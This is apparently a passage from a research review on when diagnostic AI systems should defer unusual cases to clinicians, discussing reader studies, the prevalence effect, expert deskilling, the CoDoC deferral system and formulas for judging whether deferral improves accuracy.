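Within about two months, the best model's score rose by 21 points and passed the trainees'. With only 50 cases, the model's 6-point lead over trainees could be due to chance, but the radiologists' 32-point lead over the model is too large to be. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro would have gained a lot by sending these cases to a qualified radiologist and probably nothing by sending them to a trainee. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the radiologists' lead may now be smaller.

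Microsoft's result differs sharply from the radiology result, although both tests used rare and difficult conditions. In Microsoft's test, a model could order a scan and receive the findings in words, whereas in the radiology test it had to find them in the image. A language model may have learned a rare disease thoroughly from text and still fail to recognise it on a scan, as Lynch found with skin lesions that general-purpose models could name but often didn't. A hospital could therefore have good reason to ask a radiologist to describe an unusual scan, then let the model work out the diagnosis from the description.

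## How experts perform when they receive only the cases a model gives up

Most of the comparisons so far tested experts on cases that researchers had selected, often without the patient's history and with nobody waiting for the result. After a handover, experts see a different mix of cases, have different information, and work at whatever hour the cases arrive. They may be more or less accurate than in a reader study, and the evidence doesn't support a standard adjustment to the study results in either direction.

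### Laboratory scores and clinical work

Radiologists sometimes do better with real patients than in tests. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic with their readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic on average, and their scores varied less there.

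Other comparisons found no difference. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that the radiologists in their experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference. Location alone therefore seems to matter little, although in both places the radiologists read test sets, not new patients' mammograms.

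### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

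Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in breast cancer screening. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in a single session of about three hours.

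The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

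Prevalence was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic, because the laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The clinic's miss rate is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, because it is based on 50 cancers, each read by one radiologist. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Gur and colleagues, whose radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory.

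One explanation for the prevalence effect is that people who are used to answering that nothing is there press the wrong key out of habit. That would matter less in radiology, where doctors write a report instead of pressing a key. The more common explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. They also looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was present.

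Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible. Suppose a share p of cases have the disease and missing one is k times as costly as a false alarm. A reader keeps the expected cost lowest by reporting disease whenever the evidence is at least

(1 − p) / (pk)

times as likely to come from a diseased patient as from a healthy one. If k is 20, this threshold is about 5 when 1% of patients have the disease and 0.45 when 10% do. In the second situation, the reader should report disease even when the image itself points slightly towards health.

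### Which way the effect runs after a handover

A deferral system can raise the share of abnormal cases that an expert sees. Imagine 10,000 screening exams, 100 of which show cancer. The system decides 9,500 and forwards the other 500, which include 90 of the cancers. Cancer is now present in 18% of the exams the expert reads, up from 1%. The prevalence effect should make the expert miss cancers less often and raise false alarms more often.

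Whether this improves accuracy depends on how common the disease is among the forwarded cases. The table applies the error rates that Evans and colleagues measured to 1,000 forwarded cases. It is only an illustration, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

| Cancers in 1,000 cases | Expert reads as in | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
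| 100 | Clinic | 30 | 180 | 79.0% |
| 100 | Laboratory | 12 | 243 | 74.5% |
| 500 | Clinic | 150 | 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | Laboratory | 60 | 135 | 80.5% |

When the cases include 100 cancers, the more alert reader finds 18 more of them but is less accurate overall. The two ways of reading are equally accurate when 28% of cases are cancers. Below that share, a hospital that gave all errors equal weight would conclude that its experts had got worse, even if its patients were better off.

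It is uncertain how quickly experts adjust to a new mix of cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the prevalence effect "particularly stubborn". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one helped participants detect more rare targets. That remedy used bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. A queue full of abnormal cases might work like one of these bursts, provided experts find out how their cases turned out.

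A handover doesn't always make disease more common in the expert's queue, so the hospital has to measure how common it is there. If a detector flags images because they come from a new scanner, the patients may be no sicker than other patients. If the model handles the obvious cancers itself and forwards only the cases it classifies with low confidence, the share of cancers may even fall, and experts could become less alert.

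Even when many cases in the queue are abnormal, each kind of abnormality may be extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one specific sign of it. They studied how such rarity affects search using a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of banned item. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it in 92% of cases, but when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they found it in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players of a game may be less thorough than radiologists. Still, an expert who receives one case each of 50 unusual diseases may be alert to disease in general but not to any of those 50.

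### The gorilla in the lung scan

An unfamiliar case may also contain something that the expert isn't looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how they had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times as large as the average nodule, to the last scan. The gorilla faded in and out over five images, close to a nodule.

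Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something conspicuous and unexpected while doing another task. The nodules were bright and the gorilla was dark, so the radiologists may have been filtering out dark shapes.

A radiologist who overlooks a gorilla in a scan may still do well on an unusual tumour, because a gorilla is a poor substitute for a disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on the effect in radiology, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who spot one abnormality may then be less likely to notice another. This could be a problem when a patient has both a common disease and the rare one that made the case unusual.

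The experiment is a reason to expect less of experts, but it doesn't show that a model would do better. A network trained only to find nodules can't report a gorilla either. How the system hands over the case probably matters too. Telling the expert that the scan looks unusual, and marking the strange area, encourages them to examine it with an open mind. Asking only whether there is a nodule recreates the conditions in which most radiologists overlooked the gorilla.

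### Whether experts lose skill

A reader study measures experts' performance at one point in time, but working alongside AI may change that performance. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen and switched it on or off depending on the date.

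In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after the introduction period, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than lost skill may have caused the drop, because the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this heavier workload could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel, so they could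 not check whether the doctors were hurrying. They adjusted for differences between the patients, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences probably remained.

The results on days with AI are also consistent with other causes. An earlier trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, but the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies when using it, a lower rate than before it was introduced. They may have become less careful even when using the software, or changes in patients and workload may have lowered detection both with and without it.

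A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after endoscopists stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy. The confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

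The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Deferral resembles the Polish situation because the model stays in use. But the endoscopists in both studies still examined every patient themselves, while a radiologist in a deferral system would stop seeing the cases that the model decides, and would lose practice and much of the feedback that expert intuition depends on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, so the likely size of that loss under deferral is unknown.

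### Accuracy that changes over the day

The mammography workshop with 197 radiologists suggested that experts' performance also varies from hour to hour. Mou and colleagues looked for similar changes among 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs online. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of the session to the second for only 18 people, nine of whom had failed the attention checks. Large declines within a session were therefore rare, at least in a short and easy task.

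They also drew on an earlier study of 117,402 reports by radiologists in training. As each day went on, the trainees' drafts became less similar to the versions their seniors approved, with some recovery after lunch. That pattern is consistent with fatigue, but similarity doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, because a senior may rewrite a correct report for style or rewrite less when tired.

Mou and colleagues tested their deferral system with simulated experts. They took the daily pattern from the trainees' reports and rescaled it to accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range based on three real radiologists. This variation was too small to change which cases the system should defer over the week, so they exaggerated it until the expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With this expert, a system that adapted to the time of day reached an average area under the curve of 0.837, compared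 with 0.792 for one that didn't.

Mou and colleagues call these exaggerated curves a stress test, and they have not tried the system with clinicians. Their simulated expert was also equally likely to be right on every image at a given hour, but fatigue may reduce accuracy more on difficult cases. If so, experts' accuracy would fall most on unfamiliar cases, and a reader study held on a quiet morning would overstate how well they handle those cases at night.

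### What the patient's history adds

Experts in reader studies often lack information they would have at work. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much a patient's clinical history helps, in an experiment with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can help them interpret the X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

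The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with a reference answer of 0 or 1, based on the opinions of five chest specialists. The history reduced the average distance from the reference answer by 4.0%, which is a little under one percentage point because the distance averaged about 22 points.

That is a small gain, and an AI model that used only the X-ray was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history probably made few of those radiologists more accurate than the model. The gain may also be slightly inflated, because the five specialists had seen the history and would tend to agree with radiologists who had seen it too.

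The patient's history could help much more or much less with unfamiliar cases than with ordinary ones. The researchers left out children and poor-quality images, both of which a novelty detector might flag. A history of foreign travel could settle the diagnosis of an infection that the radiologist has never seen on an X-ray, but it would add nothing when the radiologist is looking at a broken wrist. An average over ordinary patients can't show when the history would help and when it wouldn't.

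Extra information may also reduce only one kind of error. Research cited in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that earlier mammograms of the same woman mostly help radiologists avoid false alarms and do not help them find more cancers. The earlier images can show, for example, that a lump has looked the same for six years and is probably harmless. If a deferral system forwards only the newest image, the expert is likely to call back more healthy women.

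Other missing resources can matter more than the written history. Doctors in Seoul clearly outperformed an algorithm when they could examine the patient, but not when they saw only photographs, and the physicians in Microsoft's test scored 14 points higher with references. Reader studies also treat a doctor's first answer as final, whereas a doctor in a hospital may be unsure at first, order another scan and make the right diagnosis a day later. A fair comparison would credit the expert with that diagnosis but count the delay and the extra test against them, and it would let the model request the same test if it can.

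Experts may also have more time for each case after a handover. A radiologist who reads 100 scans in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes per scan. If a model takes 80 of them, the radiologist has 24 minutes for each of the remaining 20, unless the hospital employs fewer radiologists as a result. Longer viewing greatly improved people's recognition of objects in unusual poses, though it helps only when the image contains enough information.

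### What a reader study must reproduce

A reader study is evidence about deferral if its experts work as they would once the model hands cases to them. The study should use cases the system would flag, with each disease as common as it is among flagged cases in practice. A hospital can collect these cases by running the detector for some months without showing doctors its output, while they continue to decide every case. The doctors' original answers aren't enough because they read the flagged cases mixed in with ordinary ones, so experts need to read the flagged cases in a separate queue.

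Evans and colleagues' method could then test the doctors without their knowing which cases are tests. The hospital would slip old cases with confirmed diagnoses into the queue under fictitious names and keep the doctors' answers out of medical records. Evans and colleagues suggest that such a method could become part of routine quality checks. Each test case should come with the same history, earlier images and message from the model as a real case. If doctors will see the model's diagnosis in real cases, the test cases should include it too, because Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions changed radiologists' answers without making them more accurate on average.

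The test should use whichever doctors are on duty, including at night and at weekends, with their usual time and access to colleagues. It should be repeated after a year or two of deferral, in case the doctors' skills have changed.

To compare the expert with the model, a hospital needs the model's answers on the cases it gave up, and it should report missed diseases and false alarms separately for both. Studies in which half the cases are cancers can't show how many cancers the expert would miss in the hospital's actual queue. They can still show whether the expert or the model is better at ranking cancers above healthy cases, because earlier laboratory work found that prevalence did not change radiologists' ability to do this.

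Few hospitals could do all this quickly. In the example of 10,000 exams, the system forwarded only 90 cancers. If experts found 80% of them, that figure would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and many hospitals would need years to collect 90 such cancers.

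## Whether deferring flagged cases raises accuracy

Experts may do better than a model on unfamiliar cases in general but worse on the cases a system hands them, because a detector usually misses some unfamiliar cases and flags some ordinary ones. In tests that used radiologists' actual decisions, deferral made breast cancer screening more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone. It also improved three of five AI systems for tuberculosis, but not the two most accurate ones. All these systems deferred cases based on the AI's score for disease, not on how unfamiliar the image looked.

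### Deferring to someone who does worse

Jitkrittum and colleagues used two image classifiers to show that a confidence signal can send cases to a specialist that does even worse on them than the general classifier. They trained the general classifier on all the ImageNet categories and the specialist, a larger network, on every image of 119 kinds of dog but only 2% or 4% of the other images. A rule based on the general classifier's confidence forwarded difficult images of other things as well as dogs, and the specialist did badly on the non-dog images. A rule that took the specialist's confidence into account forwarded mainly dogs and was more accurate.

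Learning the specialist's confidence requires consulting it on every image, which deferral is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict, from the general classifier's output alone, when the specialist would do better. This network also outperformed the simple confidence rule. But when the specialist had seen 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the small network did well on its training data but poorly on new images.

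Deferral can also waste the second decision-maker's effort. When the researchers gave some categories random labels, both classifiers could only guess at them. The confidence rule still forwarded those images because the first classifier had low confidence in its answers. In a hospital, the same rule would forward a scan too blurred for anybody to read.

The second decision-maker in these experiments was always another classifier, but a clinician could resemble the dog specialist. For example, a dermatologist who mostly treats skin cancer might receive a queue of unusual rashes.

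### CoDoC in breast cancer screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested deferral with decisions that radiologists had made in practice. Their system, CoDoC, works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. The AI scores each image for how likely disease is. The developers use past cases with confirmed diagnoses to estimate how often the AI and the radiologists are right at each score. CoDoC then decides whether to defer a new case from its score alone, and defers it if, by these estimates, radiologists are right more often than the AI at that score.

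The table shows results at two settings, one chosen to find more cancers and the other to raise fewer false alarms. In British double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The AI had not been trained on any data from the population the American group came from.

| Screening | Measure | AI alone | Radiologists alone | CoDoC, more cancers | CoDoC, fewer false alarms |
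|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, one reader | Sensitivity | 64.9% | 62.7% | 72.6% | 64.4% |
| UK, one reader | Specificity | 93.9% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| UK, double reading | Sensitivity | 64.9% | 67.6% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| UK, double reading | Specificity | 93.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| US, new population | Sensitivity | 48.3% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 50.0% |
| US, new population | Specificity | 86.3% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

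The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC's setting for detecting more cancers would have found about 41 more cancers than a single radiologist and raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues treated a measure as no worse if it fell by less than 5 points, which is a generous allowance when nearly everyone screened is healthy. The other setting was better than the single radiologist on both measures. With double reading, CoDoC cut the number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

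The American result is the most relevant to unfamiliar cases because it tests a new domain. The AI did worse there than in Britain, and the radiologists beat it by 1.7 percentage points on each measure. CoDoC outperformed both while sending only about half of the exams to radiologists. At the setting meant to catch more cancers, CoDoC's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than the radiologists', but the 95% confidence interval was 0.4 to 13.2, so the true gain could be very small.

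The radiologists could also consult three-dimensional images of the breast, which probably explains some of their advantage. CoDoC could learn from 8,783 exams from the same population, including 139 cancers. The researchers report gains with as few as 40 local cases, but a system has no local cases to learn from when it is first used at a new hospital.

CoDoC relies on a single score, which limited its performance for women over 70 in Britain. The AI had much lower specificity than the radiologist for these women. CoDoC deferred more of their exams without using their ages and recovered much of the lost specificity, but it did not do better than the radiologist. A clinic that knows each woman's age could send all exams from this group to radiologists.

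### Two tuberculosis systems that deferral did not help

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to choose who should have Xpert, a genetic test for tuberculosis. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| AI system | AI alone: sensitivity | AI alone: specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity | With CoDoC: specificity |
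|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

All five systems had at least slightly higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists. Deferring cases still improved the first three systems, because the radiologists did better within a certain range of AI scores. For the last two, deferral raised specificity but lowered sensitivity by 1 point or more. A clinic could have made roughly the same tradeoff without radiologists by raising the score at which the AI recommends an Xpert test.

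The researchers then checked whether a better rule might have helped these two systems. They let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer and learn from the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair help, it did hardly better than the AI alone.

The check covered only deferral strategies based on the confidence score, so it doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that no deferral strategy could have achieved a significant improvement. Two X-rays with the same score can differ in ways that matter to a radiologist, and a rule that used the image or the patient's history might distinguish them. But deferral did not improve the best two systems, so a clinic that replaces its AI with a better one should test again whether deferral still helps.

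### Saving work without losing accuracy

Deferral can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 screening exams in which two radiologists read an exam only if an estimate of the AI's uncertainty showed that it was unsure, which happened in about 62% of cases. This approach detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam, and recalled almost the same number of women for further tests.

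The AI was weaker on the exams that the uncertainty estimate flagged, with an area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.96 on the others. But cancer was slightly less common among the flagged exams (8.6 per 1,000) than among the others (9.8 per 1,000), so the radiologists' queue would not have made them more alert to cancer, as a queue full of abnormal cases might.

Both this study and CoDoC's tests reused decisions that radiologists had made while reading every exam. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study from March 2026 in which radiologists actually read only about a third of the exams, while the AI cleared those it rated low risk. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The prevalence effect predicts both increases when radiologists see a higher share of cancers, but other help from the AI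 could also explain them.

### People and models outside the training data

Liu and colleagues compared people with a model on cases deliberately chosen to be unlike those it was trained on. For two tasks about criminal defendants, they trained the model only on people aged at least 25 or 26 and tested it on younger ones. For a third task, recognising a person's profession from a biography, they trained it on longer biographies and tested it on shorter ones. One group of participants worked without any AI help, as an expert who receives a deferred case might.

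| Task | Cases | People | Model | People's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release? | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 points |
| Will a defendant break the terms of release? | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 points |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 points |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 points |
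| What is this person's profession? | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 points |
| What is this person's profession? | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 points |

Deferring every unfamiliar case would have raised accuracy by at most about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and in the profession task it would have lowered accuracy by 8 points. People were not clearly more accurate than the model, even though the researchers had chosen the age and length limits, and the random sample, that lowered the model's accuracy most.

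The participants were online workers, not judges, and they had no information about the defendants that the models lacked. A judge who had questioned a defendant might do better. The models were also simple, adding up weighted features, so the results do not show how people compare with a modern model.

### A glaucoma study that leaves out the expert

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared seven methods of choosing which retinal photographs to defer when screening for glaucoma. They scored only the images the model kept, without measuring how experts performed or assuming that experts would be right. A method therefore did well if it deferred the images the model would misclassify, whether or not an ophthalmologist could read them.

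Two of the methods were forms of learned deferral, but they were trained without any expert's answers and with a fixed penalty for each deferral. They could therefore learn when the model was likely to fail, but not when an expert was likely to succeed.

One method learned to defer mainly images that showed glaucoma, even those it would have classified correctly. When the researchers added noise, it consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. Most of the methods that measured the model's uncertainty did better, and one called SWAG, which estimates uncertainty about the network's internal weights, performed best on noisy and blurred images.

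Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera absent from the training data. None of the models classified them acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. Yet experts' accuracy would have mattered most for these photographs. If ophthalmologists can read them as accurately as usual, a clinic should send every image from that camera to an ophthalmologist.

### Counting the clinician's mistakes

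In their skin study, Roy and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0.5 for referring a common condition, and 0 for referring an unseen one. These penalties leave out the clinician's own mistakes, which makes referral look worthwhile more often than it is.

Let q be the share of flagged cases that are truly unseen, and a the model's accuracy on the familiar cases it flags by mistake. If the model answers, the average penalty is q + (1 − q)(1 − a). If it refers the case, the penalty is 0.5(1 − q). Referral is better when

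q / (1 − q) > a − 0.5.

Their best system diagnosed 76.3% of the common conditions correctly. If it did equally well on the common conditions it flagged, referring flagged cases would raise accuracy whenever more than 21% of them were unseen.

If clinicians are right on only 26% of unseen cases, as dermatologists were in the 2019 skin lesion contest, the penalty for referring one rises from 0 to 0.74, and the required share rises from 21% to 50%. Under the original penalties, the system scored best when it flagged 92% of unseen conditions, but counting clinicians' mistakes would favour flagging fewer.

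### How many flagged cases must be truly new

Suppose that experts gain 20 points on truly unseen diseases, as dermatologists did over the average algorithm in the same contest (26% against 6%). Suppose also that they lose 10 points on familiar cases flagged by mistake, which is an assumption and not a measurement. If G is the gain and L the loss, deferral raises accuracy when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, or

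q > L / (G + L) = 10 / (20 + 10) = 1/3.

More than a third of the flagged cases must therefore be truly unseen. That share depends on both the detector and how common unseen conditions are. When Roy and colleagues' best system flagged 95% of unseen conditions, it also flagged 61.4% of common ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 patients.

| Patients with unseen conditions | Cases flagged | Flagged cases truly unseen | Effect per 100 flagged cases |
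|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 631 | 8% | 8 more errors |
| 20%, as in the researchers' clinics | 681 | 28% | 2 more errors |
| 44%, as in their test set | 762 | 55% | 6 fewer errors |

With the same detector, deferral would appear to raise accuracy in the test set but lower it in the clinics that supplied the images. A less sensitive setting would cause fewer false alarms and might pass the one-third mark in those clinics too, but it would leave more cases of unseen conditions to the model.

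In the 2019 contest, about 40% of the lesions flagged by a typical leading algorithm were truly unseen. At that rate, handing these cases to experts would mean 2 fewer errors per 100 flagged lesions. Such an algorithm would flag only about one lesion in 20, so this would yield one more correct answer per 1,000 patients.

The calculation can also include the cost of each referral and differences in harm. If c is the cost of a referral, and an error on an unseen disease does w times as much harm as an error on a familiar one, deferral is worthwhile when

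q > (L + c) / (wG + L).

| Cost of a referral | Harm of an error on an unseen disease | Required share of truly unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as on a familiar one | 33% |
| 3 points | Same | 43% |
| 3 points | Five times as great | 12% |
| 3 points | Half as great | 65% |

A clinic worried about rare cancers might set w high. But w could be below 1 for the 2019 contest, because most of its unseen lesions were scars and harmless inflammation, while a familiar lesion flagged by mistake may be a melanoma.

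The experts' gain on the unseen lesions that a detector catches may also differ from 20 points, so a hospital has to measure it on flagged cases.

### The test that would decide

To compare the expert with the model, a hospital needs independent answers from both on each flagged case, and a diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy, another definitive test or follow-up. Cases that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the comparison. The expert advantage is u − v, where u is the share of flagged cases that only the expert gets right and v is the share that only the model gets right.

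*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, reports how often the AI was right when it and a radiologist disagreed about a mammogram. The AI was right in 174 of 319 disagreements with senior specialists and in 560 of 838 with junior trainees. These were not flagged cases, but they show how much the result of deferring a case depends on who receives it.

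The 319 readings came from 145 patients, because several specialists read the same mammograms, so they contain less independent evidence than readings from 319 separate patients would. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, a study of language models, Yang and Wu (2026) handled this problem by calculating uncertainty from repeated resampling of whole patients, keeping all the answers about each patient together.

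The number of cases a hospital needs depends on how often expert and model disagree and on how far the advantage exceeds the cost of a referral. If d is the expected advantage, u − v, the approximate number is

n = 7.85 × (u + v − d²) / (d − c)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes a 3-point penalty for each referral.

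| Situation | Only expert right | Only model right | Advantage | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen lesions, at the contest's accuracies | 24.4% | 4.4% | 20 points | 68 |
| Frequent disagreement | 28% | 18% | 10 points | 721 |
| Less disagreement | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 305 |
| Less disagreement, small advantage | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5 points | About 3,900 |

In the first row, the expert's errors are assumed to be unrelated to the model's. If experts have a large advantage on unseen diseases, it would be fairly easy to confirm, but confirming a small advantage on images from a new scanner might take years.

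The hospital should separately analyse corruptions, new domains, unseen classes, rare cases and ordinary cases flagged by mistake. Each group needs roughly the sample size shown in the table. Experts should take a group's cases if its whole confidence interval lies above the cost of a referral, and the model should keep them if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the cost, the hospital needs more cases to decide.

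A finding about one kind of unfamiliar case is useful only if the system can recognise that kind before anyone knows the diagnosis. A new scanner is easy to identify from the image file, and software can measure blur. But a disease the model wasn't trained on may look just like a rare form of a known disease, or like an ordinary case flagged by mistake. If the system can't tell these cases apart, the hospital has to decide whether to defer them as a single group.

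Knowing that an AI's prediction has been withheld can change what experts decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. It randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see inaccurate AI predictions and 134 to a system that withheld them. Withholding the predictions partly restored clinicians' accuracy but made them more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. Clinicians who had used AI in practice did not show this increase. Some of the others may have taken the withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

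The confirmed diagnosis must be more than the expert's opinion. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely release some of an AI's answers and send the rest to people. It measures quality by experts' standards. That suits a company that wants to automate work its experts already do well, but it cannot show whether the experts are wrong more often than the AI on unfamiliar cases.

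### Alternatives to handing the case over

Even if an expert does better than the model on flagged cases, combining their answers may be better still. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, radiologists and an AI together missed only 2 of 197 hip fractures under a rule that counted a fracture if either was sure of one. Such a rule finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. It would work badly for unseen skin lesions, because the leading algorithms in the 2019 contest called almost half of them malignant.

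A joint decision can also weigh both opinions instead of accepting every positive one. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study in which the combination had an area under the curve of 0.89 on images from outside the original data, compared with 0.86 for the AI alone and 0.84 for the radiologists. This is a small improvement in a new domain.

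*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) examines rules that combine each party's estimated probability into a single yes-or-no answer. It proves that if a rule is never less accurate than the weaker party in any possible setting, it must essentially always follow the same party. The only useful exception is when another party is completely certain. To do better than following one party, a hospital would have to learn something about its own setting, such as who tends to be right when the expert and the AI disagree.

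Explaining the AI's reasoning to the expert does not reliably help either. Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the model's prediction changed. The participants found this useful, but it did not make them more accurate, and they became more likely to focus on age and race.

Another alternative is to request more information before anyone decides. Yang and Wu gave three language models the records of 50 synthetic patients at four levels of completeness. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. Even with the complete record, Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%.

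Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen chose with facts drawn at random. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis 68% of the time after a fact it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random one, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. The effect on the accuracy of its diagnoses was even less clear. More information helps most when someone knows what is missing, as with a blurred photograph that the patient can retake. The study included no clinicians, so it cannot show when asking for more information is better than deferring the case.

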